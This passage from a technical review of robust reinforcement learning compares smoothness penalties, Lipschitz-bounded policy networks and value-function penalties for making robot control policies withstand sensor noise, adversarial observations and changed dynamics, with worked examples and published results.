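| WocaR-RL | −89 (5,666) | 596 (3,317) | 185 (6,403) |
| WocaR-RL and original penalty, fixed weight | 4,397 (4,786) | 1,151 (3,147) | 4,444 (4,800) |
| Steady improvement under attack, learned weight | 4,670 (5,335) | 1,157 (2,782) | 1,603 (4,434) |

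Adding the original penalty to Radial or WocaR-RL raised the lowest reward in all six comparisons, which supports combining them whether or not the proofs hold. Used alone with a fixed weight, the penalty failed badly on Walker2d, where attacks cut the reward by 93%. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, a penalised Walker2d policy kept half its reward. The comparison is rough because the two policies came from different training runs, but the five attacks in the earlier tests may have been too few to find the policy's weak points.

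A method with a learned weight came first on every robot, but the one that won on Hopper and Walker2d came second to last on HalfCheetah. Learning the weight of the original penalty helped greatly on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but on Hopper it reduced the normal reward by 36% and gave no extra protection. Each row reports the best agent that Andam and colleagues found after trying many settings, so a typical training run may do worse.

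Even with a learned weight, somebody still has to tune the tolerance. For the Radial bound on HalfCheetah, a 20% tolerance gave a reward of 4,680 under Robust Sarsa attacks. The stricter 10% tolerance, which should have produced a more robust policy, gave 888.

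## How smooth a policy should be

Making a policy smooth requires choosing the strength of a smoothness penalty or the value of a limit on the policy's Lipschitz constant. A robot's policy must react strongly enough to stop a fall, but not so strongly that it passes sensor errors on to the motors. The best setting depends on the transition dynamics, which a penalty on the policy does not include.

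### Noisy sensors and changed dynamics

The leaning robot illustrates the trade-off, though one state variable proves nothing about real machines. Suppose its lean sensor adds an independent random error $n$ with variance 1 to every reading. With a correction of strength $k$, the loop becomes

$$s' = 1.2s - k(s+n) = (1.2-k)\,s - kn.$$

The policy reacts to the error as if it were a real lean, so the robot never settles. The current lean and the new error are independent, so their variances add. The long-run variance $v$ of the lean therefore satisfies $v = (1.2-k)^2v + k^2$, which gives

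$$v = \frac{k^2}{1-(1.2-k)^2}.$$

| Correction $k$ | Variance of the lean | Mean squared change in the action per step | Growth factor at which the robot falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.99 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 10.5 | 2.2 |

The variance is lowest at $k = 1.2 - 1/1.2$, or about 0.37. With a weaker correction, old errors fade so slowly that they accumulate, and with a stronger one the policy adds too much new error at each step.

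If a load raises the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.5, the closed-loop factor with $k = 0.37$ is 1.13 and the robot falls. With $k = 0.7$ it is 0.8 and the robot stays up, although this policy had about 48% more variance before the load. Tuning $k$ on noisy test runs under the training dynamics would therefore have led to $k = 0.37$, which fails under the load.

Other dynamics shifts favour the weaker correction. If the sensor readings arrive two steps late, the loop is stable only for $k$ between 0.2 and about 0.57. The policy with $k = 0.37$ still works, but the one with $k = 0.7$ reacts too strongly to out-of-date readings of the lean. A value of $k$ between 0.5 and 0.57 keeps the loop stable under either the load or the delay, but no value does so under both at once.

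### Limits built into the network

One way to set a policy's smoothness is to build a global limit into its network. Spectral normalisation, which Shin and colleagues used for humanoid walking, divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network if its activation functions do too. Multiplying the network's output by a chosen number changes the limit to that number. The limit holds for every observation, whereas a penalty only acts on the observations sampled in training.

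The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far above the network's true constant. Suppose the first layer keeps one input unchanged and shrinks a second to a tenth, and the next layer shrinks the first input to a tenth and keeps the second unchanged. Each layer has a constant of 1, so the product is 1, but together the layers shrink both inputs to a tenth, so the true constant is 0.1. If the product were limited to 20, a network of this kind would have a true constant of at most 2, which may be too small for the task.

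*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares several ways of building the Lipschitz limit into a policy network. Cayley layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the signal shrinks less from one layer to the next. A Sandwich layer places the activation function between two matrices and limits all three together. Individual matrices can then stretch vectors by a factor of more than 1, as long as the whole network stays within the limit.

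The policies were trained to play Pong against the built-in opponent, where the best possible score is 21. The table gives average results over four training runs. The estimated constants come from a search for the steepest change in the output, so the true constants may be larger. The last column gives the smallest change to the image, in Euclidean length, that made the policy lose on average.

| Network | Limit | Estimated constant | Score, no attack | Smallest winning attack |
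|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | already losing |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

The Sandwich network with a limit of 10 needed an attack at least ten times as large as the ordinary network did, and gave up only 0.6 points. The spectrally normalised network with a limit of 20 had nearly the same estimated constant but lost almost every point, so excessive smoothness alone does not explain its failure. Barbara and colleagues attribute the failure to the small range of functions that such a network can represent. Slow training may also have contributed, since they kept the ordinary network's training settings.

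The other task was to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other. A Sandwich network with a limit of 4 made the switch gradual and scored −157, compared with −153 for an ordinary network. The ordinary policy could not hold the pendulum up when its observations arrived 0.1 seconds late, or when an attacker changed them slightly. The smoother policy kept it up in both cases, with small swings under attack. The attacks were stronger than those in Pong because the pendulum's simulator provides derivatives, so the attacker could lower the reward directly instead of only changing the action. Reducing the limit to 3 hurt performance even without disturbances.

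### A global limit for imitation

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a global limit to behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions without a reward. The recordings came from 100 runs of a trained expert on each of four simulated tasks. Each layer of the imitating network has its own trainable limit, and a penalty applies only when the product of these limits exceeds a chosen value, so the penalty does not push the network to be smoother than that value requires.

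The table compares average rewards under true observations with those under the most harmful of three kinds of false observation (random noise, Robust Sarsa, and an attacker trained to change the action as much as possible). The false observations differed from the true ones by at most 0.1 on CartPole and 0.03 elsewhere.

| Task | Limit | Plain cloning, true | Plain cloning, worst | Limited, true | Limited, worst |
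|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 889 | 3,330 | 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 30 | 4,378 | 1,394 | 4,370 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 2,348 | 5,313 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 | 186 | 473 | 207 |

The limit reduced the normal reward by at most about 2%. It helped most on Walker2d and Humanoid, where the worst results rose by 63% and 51%. An adapted version of Shen and colleagues' adversarial penalty hardly improved on plain cloning in the worst case. But the results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 1,700 for the Walker2d policy with the limit under attack. Wu and colleagues also trained only four attackers of each learned kind at each noise level, far fewer than Andam and colleagues, and stronger attackers might shrink the differences. The tests also confirmed that the value of the limit matters, since a loose limit gave roughly the same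 results as plain cloning and a very tight one reduced the normal reward.

For policies that choose actions at random, the paper's "robustness certificate" has the same form as Bukharin and colleagues' Theorem 3.3, with a permitted loss proportional to $L_\pi\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. On CartPole, each step earns 1 point, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the largest possible value is 100. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, and a network limit of 10 becomes 20 after the conversion to action probabilities. With errors of 0.1, the certificate guarantees nothing, because it permits a loss of 20,000 points.

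For deterministic policies, the certificate requires the dynamics to be Lipschitz under total variation distance. The deterministic simulator behind Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid does not meet this condition, so the certificate does not apply to these three tasks, which have the best results.

### Neighbourhoods taken from recorded transitions

A global limit on smoothness applies equally when a foot lands and in mid-stride. Local penalties can allow different amounts of change in different states, but they need a definition of which states count as nearby. CAPS, an influential method from 2021, adds random noise of a fixed size to the state and penalises the resulting change in the action. It also penalises changes in the action from one time step to the next. The right noise size differs between tasks, and a single size may suit joint angles but not speeds.

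Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, takes the neighbourhood from the robot's own movement. If a recorded step leads from $s$ to $s'$, the comparison point is

$$\tilde s = s + u\odot(s'-s),$$

where each entry of $u$ is a random number between −1 and 1 and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Suppose one step changes the knee angle by 0.1 radians and the body's tilt by 0.01. The comparison point then differs from $s$ by at most 0.1 in the knee and 0.01 in the tilt. The penalty is the difference between the action distributions at $s$ and $\tilde s$, divided by the largest entry of $u$ in size, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero.

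The transition dynamics therefore affect the constraint, but the software reads only the recorded next state and does not need their equations or derivatives. The neighbourhood also adjusts to each state variable separately. By contrast, *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that smoothness constraints on humanoid policies typically use one limit for all directions.

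Distance is relative to the length of the step, so the constraint is stricter where the robot moves fast. For the leaning robot with a fixed amount of randomness in its actions, doubling the distance travelled in a step roughly quadruples the penalty on the same correction $k$. This helps keep consecutive actions similar, but it could be a drawback when a foot strikes the ground, because the state changes quickly just when the policy may need to react sharply.

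Kobayashi tested L2C2 on four simulated tasks with noisy observations and 18 training runs each. On Hopper, the average reward rose from 1,562 to 2,092. On Ant, it stayed about the same (2,763 against 2,724), but consecutive actions differed by 16% less. CAPS earned only 762 on Hopper and 911 on Ant because its actions barely changed, but its settings came from published code and were not tuned for these tasks. When other researchers later compared the two methods, CAPS usually gave smoother actions and L2C2 often had little effect.

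### Three faults and their repair

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, blame the implementation and identify three faults.

The first concerns the distance. L2C2 is meant to penalise differences most at points very close to $s$, but when a state has many variables, at least one entry of $u$ is nearly always close to 1 in size. With 40 variables, the largest entry is below 0.9 only 1.5% of the time, so almost every comparison point counts as distant and gets nearly the smallest possible weight. The new version raises the distance to a power that grows with the number of variables and is about 36 for 40 variables. A point at distance 0.9 then gets 31% of the maximum weight, up from 1.1%.

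The second fault is in how L2C2 measures the difference between action distributions. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation and means ten standard deviations apart, the value is already 0.999996. Moving the means slightly closer hardly changes it, so the penalty has almost no gradient where the policy is roughest. The new version uses a form of the KL divergence, which keeps growing as the means move apart.

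The third objection is to averaging. A Lipschitz constant is a maximum, but L2C2 averages its penalty over all the samples in a batch. It therefore keeps smoothing places that are already smooth and may not do enough about the worst ones. Kobayashi and Yamanaka replace the average with

$$T\,\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\ell_i/T},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the penalty at sample $i$ and $T$ is the batch average, treated as a constant. In a batch of 100 samples where one penalty is 5 and the others are 1, the ordinary average gives the worst sample 1% of the weight in the gradient. The new formula gives it 32%.

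This objection applies to most of the penalties in use, but how much it matters depends on the aim. Training has to concentrate on the states where the policy changes fastest if the aim is to lower the Lipschitz constant. Andam and colleagues showed that an average over visited states can be enough to limit the expected loss of reward from false observations. The new formula also doesn't find the true maximum, since it compares only one random point per recorded step.

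The tests used a double pendulum, Hopper and a 15-segment swimmer, with two learning algorithms and 20 training runs for each pairing of task and algorithm. The baselines were no penalty, the original L2C2, a simplified version popular in humanoid work, and LCP, a gradient penalty on the policy's log-probabilities. Test observations had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The redesigned method made the actions smoother in all six pairings and raised the reward in five. The original L2C2 had almost no effect, and LCP made the double pendulum jitter with one of the algorithms. Adding only one of the three repairs to the original achieved little, while removing one from the full version clearly worsened the results. On Ant, where the reward is for speed, stronger smoothing steadily lowered the reward.

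They also trained a smoothed policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation and ran it on the real machine. Over ten trials, it followed speed commands about as accurately as an unpenalised policy, with lower joint speeds, torques and energy use. In a harder demonstration with twice the sideways speed and no pauses between commands, the robot fell under the unpenalised policy but not under the smoothed one. Since both policies ran on the same physical robot, this demonstration tests their response to sudden commands.

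### Smooth actions over time

A policy can produce smooth actions over time and still be very sensitive to sensor errors. Suppose the action is −100 times a sideways tilt, and the tilt stays at exactly zero in training. The action never changes during training, but a tilt reading that is off by 0.01 would change it by 1. A policy can also vary smoothly with the state and still produce actions that oscillate. With $k = 2.1$, the leaning robot's policy is linear, but the closed-loop factor is −0.9, so its actions swing back and forth for dozens of steps.

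Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two properties with the chain rule. If the policy sees $o = s + n$, where $n$ is the sensor error, its action changes over time at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = J(o)\,\frac{ds}{dt} + J(o)\,\frac{dn}{dt}.$$

Here $J$ is the policy's Jacobian. A temporal penalty compares the actions at consecutive recorded states, so it reduces the first term, but it restricts $J$ only in the direction the robot moves. Errors can point in any direction, so limiting the second term requires $J$ to be small in every direction.

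Penalising every change in the action can make a policy sluggish. The action sequences 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2, 3 get the same penalty, although the first is jitter and the second may be a deliberate turn. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, instead penalise the difference between successive changes, which is 2 for the first sequence and 0 for the second. A policy could still lower this penalty by shrinking all its actions, so they also divide by the net change over two steps. In a task of following a cosine wave, their agent's average reward was −14.2, compared with −16.6 without a penalty and −20.7 with CAPS, which produced the smoothest actions but followed the wave worst.

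Kwak and Hwang add a term that uses the environment's own transitions to decide which states are similar. They treat all states that could have followed the same previous state as neighbours. A second output of the policy network, $\pi_P$, learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and the penalty

$$\|\pi(s_t) - \pi_P(s_{t-1})\|^2$$

pulls the actual action towards that prediction. The prediction approximates the average action over the possible next states, so the method needs neither artificial states nor derivatives of the dynamics. But if both the environment and the actions were deterministic, only one next state would be possible. A perfect predictor would then make the penalty zero, however abrupt the policy was.

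They combined this term with the penalty on successive changes and tested it with PPO and SAC, another standard algorithm. With PPO, the combination reduced oscillation by an average of 43% over six tasks, measured by a score that gives more weight to faster oscillations. On Hopper the score fell from 1.709 to 0.179, but the penalty on successive changes alone had brought it down to 0.241, and adding the alignment term lowered the reward from 2,963 to 2,691. The alignment term was more useful on Walker, where it lowered the score from 0.541 to 0.345 and raised the reward from 2,659 to 3,128. A simulated robot arm reached its target with an average error of 0.62 centimetres instead of 0.90. When the arm had to lift a cube, some training runs failed to learn the task properly, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to reduced exploration.

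Ahn and colleagues later found that a simple penalty on differences between consecutive actions can be enough to make a policy smooth. Their method, CATS, starts the penalty's weight at zero and increases it steadily, so that the policy learns the task before it has to act smoothly. The table shows their results with PPO.

| Method | Hopper, reward | Hopper, oscillation | Walker, reward | Walker, oscillation |
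|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,658 | 1.162 | 3,510 | 1.682 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 0.471 | 3,626 | 0.505 |
| Original L2C2 | 2,704 | 1.502 | 3,342 | 1.744 |
| Penalty on successive changes | 3,309 | 0.578 | 3,384 | 0.626 |
| Alignment with predictions | 2,780 | 0.441 | 3,754 | 0.490 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.222 | 4,071 | 0.407 |

Across five tasks and two algorithms, CATS had the lowest oscillation score in nine of ten cases and a higher average reward than the unpenalised policy in all ten.

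They also report that CATS made policies less sensitive to noisy observations, and offer a partial explanation. Suppose a policy's actions in two states are 1.0 and 0.6, and both states lead to the same next state, where its action is 0.8. The temporal penalty pulls both actions towards 0.8, which also brings them closer to each other. In general, the mean squared difference between the actions of states that share a next state is at most twice the temporal penalty. This bound doesn't cover nearby states that never share a next state. In a deterministic simulator, two different states usually share a next state only if the policy's random actions happen to lead both to it, so the evidence for the effect is mainly experimental.

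Some jitter barely reduces reward. *ZAPS-DA* (2026) describes critics that assign nearly equal values to many different actions, so the policy can jump between them. With such a critic, a small change in state can greatly change the preferred action. *POISE* (2026) therefore penalises the critic for these shifts in action and leaves the policy's own objective unchanged. On six tasks it reduced oscillation by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for the best competing method. The average reward rose by 14% on Ant and fell by 11% on Hopper. The method in *DAMPER* (2026) also earned less than the unpenalised policy on Hopper, while cutting the oscillation score from 3.061 to 0.240.

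Filtering the actions after training also removes jitter, but it delays the actions, and the leaning robot shows how a delay can destabilise a strong correction. In *ZAPS-DA*, the filter runs only during training, where it can use both earlier and later actions and so adds no delay. A second network learns to produce the smoothed actions directly, and only this network controls the robot. The first policy keeps learning from the reward alone. An earlier attempt to tune the weight of a smoothness penalty automatically either pushed the weight to its limit without smoothing the actions or made learning unstable.

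## Planning for worse dynamics by penalising the value function

The value function reflects how the environment responds to actions, which a smoothness penalty on the policy leaves out. A state has a high value only if the dynamics lead from there to good rewards. Several methods therefore use the critic to prepare a policy for changed dynamics. They estimate how far the value would fall if the next state were worse than in training, and steer the policy away from actions where the fall is large.

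### The robust Markov decision process

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition dynamics $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. The aim is to find the policy whose reward is highest under the worst dynamics in the set:

$$\max_\pi \; \inf_{P\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

An ordinary value function satisfies a consistency rule, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The robust Bellman operator puts the worst next-state distribution into this rule:

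$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \inf_{P\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $V(s')$ is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the policy's actions. Applying the operator repeatedly leads to the value of the policy under the worst dynamics.

For example, let the leaning robot's growth factor be between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on its load. If it leans by 0.1 and corrects by 0.07, its next lean is between 0.05 and 0.08. The robust operator uses 0.08, because a larger lean has a lower value.

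The operator uses the worst dynamics for each state and action separately, so the robot may be heavy when it leans forward and light when it leans back. This assumption, called rectangularity, makes the policy more cautious than a fixed load would require. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) notes that the problem can be NP-hard without rectangularity.

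Even with rectangularity, the operator is impractical for a black-box robot. Every training update would require a search over probability distributions on a continuous state space, which form an infinite-dimensional set. The recorded data also come only from the training dynamics, so they don't show where the robot would have ended up with a heavier body or a worn joint.

Domain randomisation avoids the search by drawing new physical parameters, such as mass and friction, for each simulator run and training the policy to do well on average over these runs. The engineer must decide which parameters to vary and by how much, and needs a simulator that allows it. In *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out that some disturbances, such as wear and aerodynamic effects, may be intractable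 to simulate. Another approach trains an adversary that pushes the simulated robot, but an engineer has to design the forces for each task.

### From changed dynamics to displaced states

Any change in the dynamics affects the robot only by changing its next state. Kuang and colleagues therefore search over states close to the observed next state and leave the dynamics alone. Their state-conservative operator is

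$$(\mathcal{T}_\epsilon Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s\sim P_0}\Big[\inf_{\|s'-\tilde s\|\le\epsilon} V(s')\Big],$$

where $P_0$ is the training dynamics. The environment supplies $\tilde s$ and the critic supplies the values around it, so the method needs neither the equations of motion nor a second simulator. The operator brings any two value functions closer together, so repeated application converges to a single answer.

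The displacement acts like a small, well-aimed shove at every step, not like a false observation.

Kuang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-dimensional environment that has a narrow region of high reward and a broad region of lower reward. Suppose the narrow region is 0.004 wide and has a reward of 10, the broad region has a reward of 8, and the reward is zero everywhere else. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, every point in the narrow region is within $\epsilon$ of a point with zero reward, so the policy moves to the broad region.

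If all the dynamics are deterministic and the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the training dynamics, the displaced states give the same result as the robust Markov decision process. This is because the ball then contains exactly those dynamics whose next state is always within $\epsilon$ of the next state in training.

The equivalence can fail when the dynamics may be random. Suppose a robot stands one metre from the edge of a platform, the value is 100 on the platform and 0 beyond it, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01 metres. Random dynamics could leave the robot in place with probability 0.99 and throw it over the edge with probability 0.01. This moves it one centimetre on average, so these dynamics belong to the first-order Wasserstein ball, and they reduce the expected value to 99. The state-conservative operator moves the robot by at most one centimetre, so it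 does not account for rare but large accidents and still gives 100.

Kuang and colleagues also derive the equivalence for convex value functions, because spreading out the next state then never gives a worse average value than moving it to a single point. They note that convexity can hold for linear, deterministic problems of finite length. The value function for a balancing robot usually peaks at the upright position, so it is not convex there.

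The radius also has to match the shift in dynamics. The load raised the leaning robot's growth factor from 1.2 to 1.8, and a radius of 0.005 covers that change only while the lean is below about 0.008.

### A gradient in place of a search

Finding the lowest value near every recorded state would still take many evaluations of the critic. Kuang and colleagues replace the search with a formula. For a small displacement $\delta$, the value changes by approximately

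$$V(s+\delta) - V(s) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}\,\delta_i .$$

Each state variable may move by at most $\epsilon$, independently of the others. The worst choice moves every variable by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the value, so variable $i$ contributes a loss of $\epsilon\,|\partial V/\partial s_i|$. Adding up these losses gives

$$\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} V(s+\delta) \;\approx\; V(s) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla V(s)\|_1,$$

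where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values.

If a state has value 100 and the derivatives with respect to three variables are 30, −20 and 5, then with $\epsilon = 0.005$ the worst displacement lowers the first and third variables by 0.005 and raises the second by the same amount. The absolute derivatives sum to 55, so the estimated worst value is $100 - 0.005\times 55 = 99.725$.

The formula can be wrong when the critic curves within the radius. At a peak the derivatives are zero, so the formula predicts no loss even though the value falls in every direction. A rough critic can make it overestimate the loss. If $V(s) = 100 + 0.1\sin(1000s)$, the value never falls below 99.9, but the slope at zero is 100. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives 99 at that point, a predicted loss of 1 when the largest possible loss is 0.1. Kuang and colleagues checked a critic trained on Hopper with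 SAC and found it close to linear over displacements of this size.

Their algorithm subtracts the gradient term from both the critic's learning targets and the policy's training objective. This gives lower values to places where the critic is steep, so the policy learns to avoid them, whereas a smoothness penalty would make the critic flatter everywhere.

They trained policies for four simulated tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and an inverted double pendulum), with five training runs each, and then tested them with mass and friction changed together. For Hopper, the mass ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its normal value and the friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times. The new policies were more robust to these changes than those from plain SAC and earned almost the same rewards under the training dynamics. In most tasks, they also did better than policies trained against an adversary that disturbs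 the actions.

In a comparison with domain randomisation, policies trained with either random masses or random friction handled changes in that parameter well but changes in the other poorly. The state-conservative policies handled both, although neither parameter had varied during their training.

The method replaces the list of parameters and ranges with a single number, the radius $\epsilon$, which the user still has to choose. Kuang and colleagues tuned it on altered Hopper environments and used 0.005 for all tasks. Results on Hopper changed little between 0.001 and 0.005, but policies trained with 0.01 performed poorly.

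### Searching with a smoother critic

Chen and colleagues doubted that the gradient formula is reliable for large radii, because nothing keeps the critic's gradients small. Their algorithm, PPO-PGDLC, replaces the formula with projected gradient descent and adds a smoothness penalty to the critic. The descent starts from the recorded next state and takes ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$, each in the direction that lowers the critic's value. On the wavy critic above, it finds a loss of 0.09, close to the true maximum of 0.1.

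When PPO compares the outcome of an action with the critic's estimate, it now uses $h(s')$, the worst state that the search finds near $s'$:

$$\hat\delta = r + \gamma V(h(s')) - V(s).$$

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads from one state to another, both with value 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ordinary comparison gives $1 + 49.5 - 50 = 0.5$, so the action counts as better than expected. If a state near the next one has value 49, the new comparison gives $1 + 48.51 - 50 = -0.49$, which tends to make PPO choose the action less often. PPO adds up these comparisons over the following steps, with decreasing weights.

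The critic minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s)-\bar R\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|\nabla V(s)\|_1^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the sum of the next few recorded rewards plus the critic's estimate for what follows. The worst states do not enter this target. The critic therefore estimates the value under the training dynamics, and only the policy update plans for worse ones.

The critic penalty partly counteracts the search. A flatter critic makes nearby states look less dangerous, and if the critic were completely flat, the search would find no loss. Chen and colleagues want some of this effect because they expect a rough critic to make the worst case too pessimistic.

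The experiments test the algorithm on Cartpole and Ant, averaging over four training runs per setting. Mass and friction vary over an 11 by 11 grid, with the training dynamics at the centre. The score at radius $\rho$ is the lowest average reward among the grid points exactly $\rho$ steps from the centre. At radius 3, at least one of the two factors is 0.52 or 1.48, and at radius 5 at least one is 0.2 or 1.8. The table gives the scores for $\epsilon = 0.003$.

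| Task and radius | Plain PPO | Gradient formula | Search | Search and critic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 0 | 498 | 499 | 498 | 498 |
| Cartpole, 3 | 470 | 390 | 426 | 494 |
| Cartpole, 5 | 223 | 241 | 333 | 357 |
| Ant, 0 | 6,340 | 5,700 | 5,998 | 6,985 |
| Ant, 3 | 4,993 | 4,236 | 4,714 | 5,539 |
| Ant, 5 | 4,005 | 3,419 | 3,764 | 4,223 |

On Cartpole, all four methods do equally well under the training dynamics, and the full method is 60% better than plain PPO at the largest radius. This looks like a real gain in robustness. On Ant, the full method leads by 645 points under the training dynamics but only by 219 at radius 5, where it keeps 60% of its reward and plain PPO keeps 63%. The full method's policy is better overall on Ant but no less sensitive to the changed physics.

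The results also vary erratically with $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, the full method did worse than plain PPO on Ant at every radius, although both 0.003 and 0.007 gave good results under the training dynamics. On Cartpole at radius 5, the same setting scored 143, the lowest of any method. These scores contradict the paper's claim that the full method improves on the gradient formula and the plain search at all radii for $\epsilon$ up to 0.005. The good results on either side of 0.005 suggest that four training runs were too few to average out chance.

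The critic penalty made the clearest difference when the radius was large. On Ant with $\epsilon = 0.007$, the reward under the training dynamics fell to 469 with the search alone but was 6,942 with the penalty added. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the rewards were 181 without the penalty and 3,076 with it. This fits the idea that a steep critic makes the worst case too pessimistic.

Without the critic penalty, neither the gradient formula nor the search beat plain PPO on Ant by more than 7 points at any radius. The penalty may therefore account for most of the gain on this task. Chen and colleagues didn't test PPO with a smooth critic and no search, so their results don't show whether planning for worse dynamics contributed anything on Ant.

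Experiments on the four-legged Unitree Go2 kept $\epsilon$ at 0.001 and tried four penalty strengths. The search could change only the robot's orientation and its joint positions and speeds, since commands and past actions are internal to the controller. Depending on its strength, the penalty lowered the critic's estimated local Lipschitz constant by 58% to 97%. It also lowered the policy's constant by 7% to 28%, although no training term directly penalised the policy's sensitivity.

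They then tested a grid of 49 simulated combinations of friction and added or removed mass. With the best penalty strength for each gait, the Go2 scored higher than under plain PPO near the training dynamics but lower at the edge of the grid. For bounding, it scored 14.2 against plain PPO's 11.3 at the centre, and 3.1 against 9.0 at the edge. For trotting, it scored 15.8 against 15.2 at the centre, and 11.2 against 12.4 at the edge.

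The real robot trotted under each policy with loads of 2 and 4 kilograms at three speeds, without further training. The new policy changed its actions less from step to step in all six tests, by 9% with the heavier load at full speed. It followed the commanded speed more closely in only three of the six. With the heavier load, its average speed error was lower at full speed (0.53 metres per second versus 0.67) but higher at the lowest speed (0.47 versus 0.43). The hardware results are therefore stronger evidence for smoother actions than for better performance under load.

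### When a penalty equals an uncertainty set

Both methods only approximate the worst case. Derman and colleagues prove an exact equivalence for environments with finitely many states and actions, showing that the robust value of a policy equals its ordinary value with a suitable penalty. The simplest case has known dynamics and uncertain rewards. Let $\pi_s$ be the list of action probabilities in state $s$, and let an adversary change the list of rewards there by at most $\alpha_r$ in Euclidean length. The largest loss the adversary can cause is $\alpha_r\|\pi_s\|$, which is the penalty for that state. Mixing actions reduces this penalty, since $\|\pi_s\|$ is 1 for a policy that always chooses the same action and about 0.71 for one that chooses evenly between two. A penalty that depends only on the policy therefore corresponds to uncertain rewards.

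Uncertain transitions add a second penalty, which also depends on the values. If an adversary can change the transition probabilities by at most $\alpha_P$, the total penalty in each state is

$$\|\pi_s\|\big(\alpha_r + \gamma\,\alpha_P\|v\|\big),$$

where $v$ is the list of values of all states. A planning algorithm can subtract this number at each update, so it never has to search for the worst dynamics. On a grid of 5 by 5 cells, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the search, and both gave the same values.

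Derman and colleagues limit how much the transition probabilities can change, so their penalty depends on the size of the values. The formula of Kuang and colleagues uses the slope of the values instead, because they limit how far the next state can move.

The adversary in the explicit formula is also stronger than any real environment, because its changes to the probabilities need not add up to zero. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states worth 10 and 8, so the expected value is 9, and $\alpha_P$ is 0.1. The vector (10, 8) has length 12.8, so the penalty before discounting is 1.28 and the robust value is 7.72. Even dynamics that always led to the worse state would give 8. The adversary gets below 8 by reducing both probabilities, so that they add up to only about 0.86. If they had to add up to 1, the penalty would be only 0.14.

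The guarantees require a small uncertainty set as well. For 25 states and a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha_P$ must be below about 0.002. The proof that an optimal policy exists also requires $\alpha_P$ to be no larger than the smallest transition probability. In a deterministic environment with more than one state, that probability is zero, so $\alpha_P$ must be zero and the proof does not cover uncertain transitions.

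### Uncertain parameters

On a robot's continuous state space, the list of all values is infinitely long. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, therefore define the uncertainty set over a finite number of parameters $w$, such as masses and friction coefficients. Their Uncertainty Set Regularizer requires a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a;w)$ that can be differentiated with respect to $w$. If the parameters can deviate from their normal values $\bar w$ by at most $\alpha$, the penalty is

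$$\alpha\int \big\|\nabla_w P(s'\mid s,a;\bar w)\,V(s')\big\|_2\,ds'.$$

A black-box environment doesn't provide such a function, so Zhang, Wang and Boedecker place a Gaussian distribution of fixed width around each recorded next state and use its centre and width as the parameters, in place of masses or friction. Moving the centre displaces the next state, much as the state-conservative method does.

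This penalty can also overstate the danger, because the norm is inside the integral, which in effect lets the adversary choose different parameters for each possible next state. Suppose every state has a value of 100, so no change in the dynamics could matter. With a Gaussian of width 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.001$ for its centre, the formula still subtracts about 0.8 at every step.

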